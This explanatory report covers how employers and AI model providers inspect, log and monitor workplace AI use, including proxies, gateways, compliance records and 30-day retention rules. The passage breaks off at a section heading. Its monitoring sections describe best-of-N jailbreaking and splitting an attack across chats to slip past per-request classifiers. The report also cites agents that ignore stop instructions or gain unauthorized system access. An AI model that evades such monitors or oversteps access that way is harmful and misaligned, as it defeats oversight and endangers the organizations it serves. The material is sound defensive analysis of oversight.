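# Who is responsible for AI safety at work: the model provider or the organization that deploys it

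## Who runs which safeguards between an employee and an AI model?

Many employers now let staff use large AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to draft documents, search records, write code and operate other software. The model usually runs on computers owned by its maker or a cloud company, so a request passes through the employer's equipment and then through theirs, and each organization can check it. The employer checks because it has duties to its clients, regulators and staff. The model's maker checks because a powerful model can help someone do serious harm or, when working on its own, do things that nobody asked for. Neither set of checks covers everything, so it is often unclear who should have caught a given problem.

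### The parties

The employee types a prompt or sets an agent to work. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a browser or a database to carry out a task with many steps. The employer decides which AI services staff may use and what information they may enter, and it often hires a security vendor to read the traffic. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) names Netskope, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Zscaler among the vendors whose servers can check what staff send to Claude models.

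The application maker writes the program the employee types into. The maker may be a software company that has added an AI feature to its product, or the employer's own developers. A cloud company may resell access to the model. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI through its Bedrock service. The model provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains the model and offers it to others.

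One company often fills several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, both trains the models behind ChatGPT and makes the application. When different companies fill the roles, each can blame another. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes a customer-service chatbot that an attacker tricks into exposing personal data. In such cases, the model provider typically blames the customer's configuration, the cloud company blames its tenant, and the application team blames the model's limits.

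### One client file, three routes

Take an analyst at a bank who has to write a credit memo. The analyst has a client file with names, income, account balances and a loan history, and pastes it into an AI system with the instruction to draft two pages. The analyst could do this in three ways:

- **(a) The enterprise account.** The bank has bought accounts from the model provider, and the analyst signs in with a work address.
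- **(b) The in-house application.** The bank's developers have built a memo-drafting tool that calls the model through the provider's programming interface (API), either directly or through a cloud company.
- **(c) The personal account.** The analyst signs in to an account opened with a private email address, perhaps without the bank's knowledge.

The words on the screen may be identical in all three cases. What changes is who can read, alter, block or keep them.

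### From the keyboard to the model and back

The enterprise account best shows the full path a prompt takes, and Anthropic documents its version in detail. Software on the analyst's laptop or in the browser can read the prompt before it leaves the laptop. The bank's network proxy, a server that office traffic passes through, can also read it if the bank has set up the proxy to decrypt that traffic.

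The request then reaches Anthropic's servers, where the bank can have it held for inspection. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, before the model runs, Anthropic sends the conversation to a server that the bank or its vendor operates and waits, by default for up to five seconds, for a verdict of allow or deny. If the verdict is deny, the model never receives the request, and the analyst sees a message with the reason. If the bank's server doesn't respond, a setting the bank chose in advance determines whether Anthropic blocks the prompt or lets it through uninspected.

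At this checkpoint, the bank's server can only allow or deny, so it cannot remove the account numbers from the client file and pass the rest. It receives text extracted from attachments but no images, so a screenshot of the file would go through unchecked.

Anthropic also screens requests as they arrive, using classifiers, which are models trained to recognize particular kinds of content. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, these classifiers apply to all traffic, even where a customer has an agreement that Anthropic will not store its prompts. With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic could reroute questions about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry to an older model instead of blocking them. This happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's figure in Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. The model itself may also refuse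 certain requests because the provider has trained it to do so.

If the request passes, the model may call a tool before writing the memo, for instance to search the bank's document store. The bank can choose to have its server approve such calls before they run, and the server also checks what the tool returns before the model reads it. The finished reply goes straight to the analyst, so the server cannot catch a loan figure that the model invented.

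Anthropic's checkpoint doesn't store prompts, but the application does, and on claude.ai even a message that the bank blocked stays in the conversation. The bank can retrieve chats and files later through a separate channel, described in Anthropic's *Compliance API*. Anthropic's *Visibility* advises administrators to switch this channel on before staff get access, because it captures some records only while it is running and nobody can add the missing ones later. OpenAI gives employers comparable powers, and its *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns staff that an administrator may be able to read, export, keep or delete their prompts, files and outputs.

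#### When the bank builds the application

With the in-house application, the bank's own program sits between the analyst and the model. Its developers can replace client names with codes before anything leaves the bank, and they can check the reply before the analyst sees it. This gives the bank more control than the enterprise account does, but the bank has to build these safeguards itself. Anthropic's checkpoint does not cover requests that arrive through the API, Bedrock or Google Cloud. The compliance channel also provides less to API customers, who get a feed of events, such as who did what and when, without the text of any prompt. If the developers never wrote a logging function, the bank may have no record that the client file left the bank.

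When an organization buys the model through a cloud company, the provider's side of the checks also moves to that company. AWS says in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it stores and processes any retained prompts and replies itself and does not share them with the model provider. This arrangement is recent. In June 2026, InfoQ reported in *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* that customers could use Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock only if they agreed to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. In *Data retention*, AWS now describes that data-sharing setting as legacy and says that any human review a model requires takes place inside AWS, so the company that trained the model may never hold a copy of the client file.

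#### When the analyst uses a personal account

The bank has far fewer safeguards here, and most of them operate at the edge of its own network. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* explains that the bank's proxy can attach a list of approved accounts to every request, and Anthropic then refuses any account that is not on the list. OpenAI's *Corporate network controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a similar block, which also works in the ChatGPT apps on employer-managed devices. Neither measure applies to an analyst using a private laptop at home.

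Once the file is inside the personal account, the bank normally has no administrator access to it, but the model provider holds a copy. Anthropic's 2026 change to its storage rules did not affect consumer accounts because the company already kept their prompts and replies, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A violation in a personal OpenAI account could also affect a work account if the person has connected the two through OpenAI's account switcher, because OpenAI reserves the right to enforce its usage policies across connected accounts.

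| Route | What the bank sees | What the bank can stop | What the model provider sees | What the model provider can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Enterprise account | Prompts and tool use as they happen, if it sets up the checkpoint; chats and files afterwards | Prompts and tool calls, but not replies | The whole exchange | Requests its classifiers flag; the account itself |
| (b) In-house application | Whatever its developers choose to log | Anything, in either direction, if its developers build the control | The whole exchange if the bank connects directly; on Bedrock, AWS holds any stored copies | Flagged requests and access to the model; on Bedrock, AWS can suspend access |
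| (c) Personal account | Nothing inside the account; at most, traffic from its own devices and network | Sign-in from its own network and managed devices | The whole exchange, which it stores under consumer terms | Requests its classifiers flag; the account itself |

### What each side looks for

The employer mostly looks for leaks and broken rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, customers most often use the checkpoint for data loss prevention, which means scanning prompts for confidential material and denying those that contain it. It can also enforce company rules, such as which models a team may use and when. Vendors that read stored chats have similar aims. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* describes one of them, Akto, as a tool for finding exposed data, policy violations and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document to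 hijack the model.

Model providers concentrate on dangerous misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs that someone is using stolen credentials. Providers also watch for agents that exceed their instructions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of a system that continues after its user has told it to stop. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database.

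These searches overlap little. The analyst's request to summarize a client's finances is harmless by the provider's standards, and the provider cannot tell whether the analyst has permission to see that client's file. The bank's scanner, however, may stop the request at the first account number. If a colleague asked for working code to break into a payment system and included no client data, a scanner that looks only for confidential material would miss the request, but the provider's classifiers are designed to catch requests like this.

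Neither side could easily take over the other's work. The bank knows its clients, staff and rules. The provider can compare activity across many customers, which matters when an attack is spread across many targets. Pogorelec cites an operation documented by Anthropic that targeted roughly 50 organizations. In it, one agent handed attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from session to session. A single targeted company would have seen only its own part of the operation.

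The two searches overlap when the AI model acts as an agent. If an agent working for the bank breaks into a database, both the provider and the bank have reason to want the alert, because the provider's model has misbehaved and the bank has a security breach.

### Provider, deployer, controller, processor

European law's terms for the two main roles do not fully match everyday usage. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the EU AI Act, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. It defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The law firm Freshfields adds that the deployer role applies to AI systems, not to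 general-purpose models as such.

With the enterprise account, the model provider is the "provider" under the Act and the bank is the "deployer." With the in-house application, the bank can be both. The Act counts supply for a company's own use as putting a system into service, so a bank that builds a memo tool under its own name can be the tool's provider and its deployer, while Anthropic or OpenAI remains the provider of the model inside it. Another law firm, Steptoe, therefore advises companies in *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) to assess and document their role separately for each system and model. The personal account is the hardest to classify. The exception for personal activity does not seem to apply because the analyst is working, but it is hard to say that the bank is using the system under its authority when it never approved the account.

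Data protection law uses different terms, "controller" and "processor". A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions.

### Why the split became pressing in 2026

Before June 2026, eligible business customers could use Anthropic's models under zero data retention, an agreement that the provider keeps no prompts or replies after processing a request. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30 days of storage, saying that some misuse shows up only across many requests. Many companies in regulated industries told Anthropic that they had difficulty using models on those terms. Concern about agents was also growing, and on July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires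 data logs* (2026) describes how the two companies' positions then diverged. In August, OpenAI previewed a way to look for patterns of misuse without keeping readable copies of customers' data. Anthropic followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the records in the customer's own cloud account and alerts the customer's security team. It opened as a public beta in November. The 30-day rule remains Anthropic's default for its strongest models, but eligible customers have a temporary exemption, which on Bedrock is due to end on December 31, 2026.

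## How do employers inspect what staff send to AI systems?

The bank can check the analyst's prompt on its network, on the analyst's laptop, at a gateway in front of the model provider's programming interface, or in the records the provider keeps afterwards. Each method misses some prompts, so a bank that wants broad coverage has to combine several. The bank may not be legally allowed to read everything it can capture.

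### On the network: a proxy that decrypts web traffic

Browsers use a protocol called TLS to encrypt what they send to sites such as ChatGPT. A device on the office network can normally see which site the analyst has opened but not the text of the prompt. To read the text, the employer runs a proxy that sits inside the encrypted connection. Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018), in *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, describe how this works:

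1. An administrator adds the proxy's own certificate to the list of issuers that each work laptop trusts.
2. When the analyst opens an AI site, the proxy intercepts the request and answers in the site's place, using a certificate it has just created in the site's name.
3. The browser trusts that certificate and encrypts the prompt for the proxy, which decrypts and scans it.
4. The proxy either blocks the prompt or opens a second encrypted connection to the real site and sends it on. The reply comes back the same way.

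The analyst sees no warning, and would have to look up who issued the certificate to notice the proxy.

This kind of proxy can block as well as record. It can also read what staff type into personal accounts if they use a work laptop whose traffic passes through it, but it cannot read prompts from a private phone on a mobile network or from a home computer.

The proxy also misses much of what happens after a request reaches another company. If an employee clicks an AI button built into the bank's customer database, the laptop contacts the database company, whose servers then call the model, so the full prompt never crosses the bank's network. Agents create a similar gap. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks Cowork, the company's agent for office work, to find tomorrow's calendar, and a connector hosted by Anthropic fetches it from Microsoft's office software. A proxy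 at the bank could read the question and the final answer, but the tool call passes between Anthropic and Microsoft.

### On the device: browser extensions and local programs

A browser extension can read the prompt before the browser encrypts it, so it does not need a special certificate. When an analyst pastes a client file into a chat window, the extension can scan the text and record it, show a warning or stop the upload. The extension keeps working when the analyst takes the laptop home.

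Extensions cover only browsers that the employer manages. Microsoft, for example, says the audit function in Purview, its compliance software, can record the use of other companies' AI applications in managed browsers. Coding agents and desktop applications run outside the browser and need their own controls. CrowdStrike, a security vendor, documents one for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If a developer submits a prompt containing a US Social Security number, a small program called a collector intercepts the prompt and CrowdStrike's service returns a decision to block it. Claude Code shows a message instead of processing the prompt. CrowdStrike recommends that companies install the collector through centrally managed settings, because users could otherwise disable it.

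Device inspection can cover an agent's tool calls if the agent runs on the laptop and gives the inspection program access to them. It misses private phones and computers, agents that run in a provider's cloud, and AI features that other companies run on their own servers.

### At a gateway in front of the API

The bank's in-house memo tool sends its requests from a server, so a browser extension or a program on the analyst's laptop cannot inspect the final text sent to the model. The bank's developers can instead route each request through a gateway, which scans the text, attaches the bank's access key and forwards the request to the model provider. The reply also returns through the gateway.

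A gateway can block, record and rewrite messages, so it is a good place to replace client names with codes and restore the names in the reply. The tool calls that the memo tool carries out are also visible at the gateway, because the model's reply contains the call and the next request contains the result. Changes a tool makes in another system are visible there only if the result includes them. A developer who calls the provider directly with a separate key bypasses the gateway.

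For enterprise accounts, where the employer does not run the application, Anthropic's inference hooks provide a similar check on Anthropic's side. Before they launched in August 2026, Anthropic offered built-in blocking only in Claude Code. The check is tied to the account instead of the device, so Anthropic can apply it in its mobile apps and in Slack as well as on the web. A bank analyst who uses the work account on a private phone is therefore still subject to the bank's check.

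Each request that a hook inspects contains the whole conversation, so a blocked message is sent again with the next one, and a server that scans everything will block that request too. The analyst then has to edit the original message or start a new chat. If the bank's security server keeps failing, Anthropic stops contacting it for a time and applies the bank's chosen fallback to every request. An outage at a security vendor could therefore stop the bank's staff from using Claude or let all their prompts through unchecked.

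The hooks also do not cover some activity. Anthropic does not send the model calls behind its hosted code reviews and security scans to the employer's server. It warns customers not to rely on the hooks alone for voice conversations, because a small share of tool calls goes unchecked.

### Afterwards: the provider's own records

The employer can also ask the provider for its records. These can show what staff did on any device while signed in to a work account, but checking them cannot block a prompt.

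To use Anthropic's Compliance API, for example, the bank's most senior administrator switches it on and creates an access key. The bank's software, or a vendor's, then uses the key to request records from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026), customers of Claude Enterprise, the plan for large organizations, can retrieve the content of chats, uploaded files and projects. Both they and customers of the developer platform can retrieve activity events, such as logins and changes to settings. New events become available within a minute.

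Anthropic has since added transcripts of sessions in its agents and office add-ins. A transcript includes the user's prompts, the model's replies, and the tool calls with their results, so the bank could see that an agent had opened a client file and what text it read. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* shows that coverage depends heavily on how the employee reaches the model:

| How the employee uses Claude | What the Compliance API returns |
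|---|---|
| Chat with an enterprise account | Prompts, replies and files |
| Cowork, or Claude Code on the employee's machine, with an enterprise account | Transcripts that include tool calls |
| Claude Code with a developer-platform key | Activity events, without a transcript |
| Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry | No transcript |
| Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud | No transcript |
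| An in-house application with a developer-platform key | Activity events, without prompts or replies |

A developer can therefore switch from a recorded session to an unrecorded one by changing how they sign in to Claude Code. Anthropic also excludes sessions under a zero data retention agreement, so an employer that stops Anthropic from keeping prompts can't read them this way.

The transcripts that exist are incomplete. By default, Anthropic cuts off each tool input and each piece of text in a tool's result at 10,000 bytes (a few pages of English text), though customers can request a limit about a hundred times higher. Transcripts leave out the model's written reasoning and don't include PDFs or images in full. They also omit anything that happened on the laptop without reaching Anthropic's servers.

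Anthropic keeps activity events for six years but applies the customer's retention rules to chats and files. If the analyst deletes a chat, the API still shows that it existed and when the analyst deleted it, but the text is gone. A bank that needs the text as evidence has to copy it before then. Forcepoint, a vendor in Anthropic's directory, advertises that its connector loads past activity as soon as a customer installs it. That can work for chats that Anthropic still stores, but the event feed goes back no further than the day the customer first enabled the API.

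#### What the 28 integrations added

On May 21, 2026, Anthropic announced 28 integrations that bring these records into security and compliance products. Help Net Security's *Anthropic adds 28 security and compliance integrations for Claude* lists Microsoft Purview and products from Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Netskope and Zscaler among them. The number of integrations has since passed 100. The main benefit is that a bank can apply the rules and alerts it already uses for email and file storage without writing its own software to collect the records.

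The products handle the data differently. According to the vendors' descriptions in Anthropic's directory, Global Relay archives conversations for financial firms that must keep records, Harmonic Security classifies each interaction, and Datadog collects audit logs from the developer platform. Those logs contain no prompts, so a bank that connected only Datadog could see who created an access key but not what anyone asked the model. A buyer needs to ask which records a product retrieves, because the description "integrates with Claude" does not specify them.

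#### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI announced compliance tools for ChatGPT Enterprise in July 2024, and in December 2025 it moved its Compliance API into a broader service for exporting logs. According to an update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), customers receive unalterable log files within minutes, each covering a set period. Like Anthropic's API, the service gives employers a record after staff have used the system.

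Microsoft provides an AI assistant, Copilot, and also sells Purview, software that inspects its competitors' products. Microsoft says that Purview covers its own Copilots, connected enterprise applications such as Claude Enterprise and ChatGPT Enterprise, and AI sites detected through browser activity, such as DeepSeek and the consumer version of ChatGPT. One customer can therefore combine retrieved records with inspection on the device. Microsoft's *Deploy Collection Policies for AI Interaction Locations* lists what the policies can collect: prompts, responses, the content they refer to, the time and the user's identity.

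Coverage is better for Microsoft's own products. Audit logs for Copilot come with a Microsoft 365 subscription, but Microsoft charges extra, based on use, for logs of other companies' AI. On outside sites such as Gemini, Microsoft supports data loss prevention but not sensitivity labels, which mark a document as confidential. *Extending Purview Into Enterprise Claude and Enterprise ChatGPT* describes the ChatGPT connector as more mature than the one for Claude. The ChatGPT connector imports the text of prompts and responses, which Purview can then classify and search.

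Collab365's *Microsoft releases guide for collecting Copilot data in eDiscovery searches* notes that even Copilot's audit logs leave out the full text of prompts, so investigators must search the places where Microsoft stores it, such as Exchange mailboxes. Legal holds, which are instructions to preserve material for a lawsuit, don't cover Copilot's "memories".

### When an alert does not stop the upload

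A case at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks, illustrates the difference between recording uploads and blocking them. In January 2026, Politico's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* reported that the agency's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The uploads set off several automated security warnings, according to four Department of Homeland Security officials. Cyber Security News' *CISA Chief Uploaded Sensitive Documents into Public ChatGPT* adds that the documents were marked "for official use only."

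In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*, the agency confirmed that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT under an authorized temporary exception and said it otherwise blocked the site by default. It did not confirm the uploads or the alerts, which only unnamed officials have described. The agency dated the last use to mid-July 2025, but the officials placed the uploads in early August. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Gottumukkala on February 5 to ask whether the report was accurate.

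If the officials are right, the agency's software recognized the documents, but they still reached OpenAI. The exception had apparently given one user access to the site without adding a check that could block individual files. After an upload, an employer can investigate and ask the provider to delete the material. Grassley asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI to request deletion.

### How the software recognizes sensitive content

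Wherever the employer inspects a prompt, software has to check whether the text is sensitive. It can do this in several ways, and many products combine them.

The simplest check is **pattern matching**, which looks for text with a known form, such as the nine digits of a Social Security number. It is fast, and the employer can see why it raised an alarm. It would probably find the account numbers in the analyst's client file, but it would miss a sentence such as "our largest hotel client has stopped paying its loan." It might also flag a nine-digit invoice number by mistake.

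The bank fingerprints documents it wants to protect, using software that stores short codes calculated from passages in them. The software then calculates codes for each prompt in the same way and looks for matches. This can catch a copied paragraph even if it contains no numbers. It works poorly if the analyst rewrites the paragraph or uses a document the bank has not yet fingerprinted.

A classifier trained on enough credit memos can recognize a new one even if no passage matches an old document. Microsoft says that Purview can apply trainable classifiers to prompts and responses, alongside definitions of particular kinds of sensitive information. But classifiers make mistakes on unfamiliar text, and it may be hard to explain to an analyst why one blocked a prompt.

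**Language models as judges.** The bank writes a rule in ordinary language, such as "staff may not share details of a client's financial difficulties", and a language model decides whether a conversation breaks it. In Anthropic's directory, Lumia Security describes policies that customers write this way, and Dash Security says it uses the intent of a conversation to separate real threats from harmless activity. A language model has the best chance of catching the sentence about the hotel client, but it is likely to be slower and more expensive than a pattern check. It may also judge similar prompts differently, and instructions hidden in a document could mislead it.

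All of these methods need text to work on. Zscaler, which sells inspection software, describes screenshots as a blind spot because images bypass most text-based inspection. Some software can extract text from images, but only if it receives the image.

There appears to be no published independent test of how well these products find confidential material in AI prompts. The available figures come from vendors. Cyera, for example, advertises "95%-precision" data classification in Anthropic's directory, meaning that 95% of the items it flags as sensitive really are. Even if that figure held for prompts, it would not show how many sensitive prompts the software missed. The directory does not describe the test behind the figure.

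Testing is also inconsistent for related filters that detect prompt attacks. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on one such filter, reports that published evaluations use ad hoc datasets, do not disclose the threshold for raising an alarm, and define attacks differently.

An employer can get better evidence of how well the software works by testing it on its own traffic. Anthropic's hooks have a "shadow mode" in which the security server returns verdicts but nothing is blocked. The employer could run it for a month and have staff review a sample of unflagged prompts to find what the software misses, and a sample of flagged ones to estimate how many false alarms staff would face. There can be many false alarms when most prompts are harmless.

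### What inspection costs

#### Another company may hold the prompts

An employer that hires an inspection vendor often gives that vendor the material it wants to protect. If the bank uses Palo Alto Networks as its security server, Anthropic sends the conversation to the vendor's Prisma AIRS service before it reaches the model. A vendor that uses the Compliance API may hold a key that gives access to the whole organization's chats. Anthropic's agreement to keep no prompts does not limit what the vendor keeps, so the bank needs a separate agreement with the vendor.

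Attackers can also gain access through the inspection software itself. Cyberhaven sells data loss prevention software that includes a browser extension. *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024), written by the company's chief executive, reports that an attacker phished an employee's Chrome Web Store credentials on December 24, 2024, and then published a malicious version of the extension. The malicious code was active for about 25 hours. Browsers that updated automatically during that time could have lost cookies and logged-in sessions, which can let an attacker into an account without a password.

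Ting first reported that the attacker was after logins to social media advertising and AI platforms. In January, Cyberhaven's *Additional data recently discovered via telemetry gathered by our 24.10.6 extension* (2025) reported that the exposed data still appeared to be limited to Facebook accounts. On a tiny share of affected machines, the company had found a configuration file that listed ChatGPT addresses, but the file disabled the code's ability to send data. There is no sign that the attack exposed ChatGPT prompts. The attack does show how much access an extension has, and that an attacker with one stolen vendor login can use that access against the vendor's customers.

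Gateways carry a similar risk because they hold keys to many services. Developers use the LiteLLM package to connect applications to different model providers, including as a gateway. Two versions of the package contained code on March 24, 2026 that stole API keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and sent them to an attacker's server, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog. A bank that ran either version could have exposed its cloud accounts and databases as well as the prompts passing through its gateway.

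#### Decrypting proxies can weaken connections

A decrypting proxy replaces the encrypted connection between an employee's browser and an AI system with two connections, one from the browser to the proxy and one from the proxy to the AI system. The browser can check only the first, so the employee will not know if the proxy handles the second badly.

The largest measurement of this problem, *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017), is now old. It examined nearly eight billion connection attempts to Firefox's update servers, a set of shopping sites and the network company Cloudflare. Each browser opens an encrypted connection in a characteristic way. When a connection was labelled as coming from Firefox but did not open the way Firefox does, the researchers could tell another program had intercepted it. They found interception in 4.0% of Firefox update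 connections, 6.2% of shopping connections and 10.9% of US connections to Cloudflare.

The researchers then compared the security of intercepted connections with what the browser would have provided without interception. Among connections intercepted by devices on a network, 62% were less secure and 58% had severe weaknesses. The researchers also tested twelve corporate devices and found that eleven of them, on their default settings, exposed connections to known attacks. They did not test Zscaler's cloud service, because the company did not provide a trial.

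A year later, Waked and colleagues tested thirteen products with their default settings. Four did not check the certificates of outside websites at all. If the bank used one of these, an attacker between the bank and ChatGPT could pose as ChatGPT and read the analyst's prompts, while the browser showed a normal secure connection. Three products used keys the manufacturer had generated in advance, so anyone with a copy of the product could extract the key and impersonate websites to its users.

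In 2019 the US National Security Agency warned about TLS inspection. It considered the main risk to be that an attacker would misuse the proxy's power to issue certificates that the employer's computers trust, and added that employers could reduce the risks (quoted in Schneier on Security, *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection*, 2019).

In 2022, Berbecaru, Sisinni and Simone tested how four interception programs handled 49 faulty or unusual certificates (*On the Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Processing in Transport Layer Security Interceptors*, 2024). The two proxies, Mitmproxy and Squid, rejected many malformed certificates. But both proxies and one of the two antivirus programs accepted a certificate that its issuer had revoked. Issuers revoke a certificate when, for example, someone may have stolen its key.

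These studies identify three things an employer can check before decrypting staff traffic: whether the proxy validates outside certificates, whether it rejects revoked ones, and who can access its private key. They do not establish how secure the proxies in use in 2026 are, because most of the tested products are several versions out of date, and the 2022 sample was small and included no large vendor's cloud proxy.

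#### Redaction can hide context from the provider

Redaction protects clients, but it can also remove information that the provider's safeguards use. Suppose a security engineer at the bank asks a model to test a login page for weaknesses. Naming the bank's own test server in the prompt gives some evidence that the work is legitimate, while naming another company's server is a reason for concern. If a gateway replaces both names with "SITE_1", the two requests look the same, and the provider might block the legitimate test or allow the attack.

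Redaction could also make it harder for the provider to connect requests over time. If the gateway gives the same target a new code in every session, the provider may not notice that someone using a stolen account keeps returning to it. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often this happens or how much it affects the provider's classifiers. Hiding the client's name in the credit memo probably makes little difference, since the name has little bearing on whether the request is dangerous. Redaction matters more in security work, where the same instructions can be a test or an attack depending on the target.

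Anthropic's hooks avoid this problem because they cannot rewrite prompts. With its own gateway, the bank could replace each name with the same code every time, so the provider would still see some of the pattern. But anyone who obtained the prompts could then identify the client more easily.

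## What do model providers monitor, and who keeps the records?

A model provider can check a request while the model is answering it. It can also review the request days later, but only if somebody has kept a copy. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and their business customers argued about whether copies had to be kept, who should hold them and who should read them when software found something suspicious.

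### From the first scan to a closed account

The provider's first check is the real-time classifier. It needs no stored text, so it also runs for customers with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under such agreements to enforce its usage policy. If the cyberattack classifier flagged the bank's memo tool forty times in a week, Anthropic would have a record of the forty flags but not the prompts that caused them.

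Without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, software can also search past requests. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of all API use for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts, replies and classifier results. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or someone else from harm.

A person may then read what the software has flagged. Anthropic says its staff cannot open stored business conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. OpenAI also uses outside companies for this work. According to OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, these companies receive content only after a flag and keep samples only during the review. A bank that wants to know who might read its prompts must therefore ask about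 contractors as well as employees.

If the provider concludes that someone has broken its rules, it can restrict or close the account, though the customer may dispute the decision. The provider may also keep the evidence much longer than usual. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and replies for up to two years, even for customers with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement.

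### Why checking each request alone can miss an attack

A request usually includes the earlier messages in its conversation, so a classifier can detect a plan that unfolds within a single chat, but it has no access to other chats. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access and which security tools can detect it (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*).

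At the bank, a longer version might look like this:

1. On Monday, a user asks which versions of a file-transfer program have known security flaws.
2. On Tuesday, in a new chat, the user asks how administrators usually set up remote access to a server that runs the program.
3. On Thursday, a second account asks which monitoring tools notice large transfers at night.
4. On Friday, the first account asks for a script that compresses a folder and uploads it in small pieces.

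Any of these questions could come from a security engineer doing ordinary work, and a classifier strict enough to block all four would make the model useless to that engineer. But together, the questions look like preparation for stealing data. The monitoring system can detect that on Friday only if it still has Monday's question and can connect the two accounts.

Repetition can also defeat a filter that checks each prompt separately. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 of them would give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Real variations resemble each other, so the true figure would differ, but a filter that performs very well on single prompts can still be weak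 against an attacker who keeps trying. Software that could compare the 300 prompts would detect the attack much more easily.

#### Stolen business accounts

Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior. A thief with the bank's access key sends requests that look as if they come from the bank, so a single request may reveal nothing, but a change in the pattern of requests might. If a key that has only been used to draft credit memos is used to write network scanners at three in the morning, something is probably wrong, but the monitoring system needs a baseline of the key's normal traffic to detect the change.

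The bank may have trouble detecting the use of a stolen key on its own, because the thief can bypass its gateway. The bank might learn of the theft from an unusually large bill.

#### Why the provider wants the text

A provider could keep only a short summary of each request, such as a category and a risk score, and delete the text. This would catch a user who sets off forty alarms. It would be little help in detecting the four questions above, because each would get a low score when it was asked and the summary might leave out the detail that later connects them. Keeping the text also lets the provider search past requests after it learns of a new method of attack.

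The technical question behind the dispute is how much detail is enough. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behavior over time without storing some information. Gogia thinks the companies disagree about how much raw content they need in addition to the signals, and about where the evidence should be kept.

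Even full records, if kept for only 30 days, hold at most one question at a time from an attacker who asks one every six weeks.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring storage of all prompts and replies for Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. The rule applied on every platform that offered the models, including Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic calls models under this rule Covered Models and has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. The material must be kept for a minimum period, after which Anthropic deletes it automatically unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires keeping it longer.

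Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements could keep those agreements for older models, but to use Fable 5 they had to turn on data storage for at least part of their organization. On Anthropic's own platform, a customer could turn it on for one workspace and leave the others under ZDR, while on Microsoft Foundry the customer needed a separate Azure subscription. Requests to Fable 5 from a workspace without storage returned an error.

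Much workplace use was never under ZDR. Anthropic's ZDR agreements do not cover the chat window of its enterprise accounts, so nothing changed for an analyst who pasted the client file there. The rule affected the in-house memo tool and developers using Claude Code under ZDR. Companies often used these tools for their most sensitive work because they could promise clients that the model provider would keep nothing.

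Anthropic argued that espionage and data extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests, and that a model this capable made them more dangerous. It denied that it wanted the data for training. In mid-August, in a risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule, and it saw real risks for its business, especially if competitors did not do the same.

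The customers Anthropic consulted generally accepted the security case but had practical objections. By Anthropic's account, a company that lets another supplier store its data may have to notify all its own customers and change their contracts, and it has to meet its internal rules for storing and auditing the data. Human review raised a separate problem because some of the text may be privileged legal advice, information that could move a share price or reports of a drug's side effects. Rules often restrict who may see such material, and an Anthropic reviewer investigating a possible cyberattack would not be among the people permitted.

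### OpenAI's alternative and Anthropic's revision

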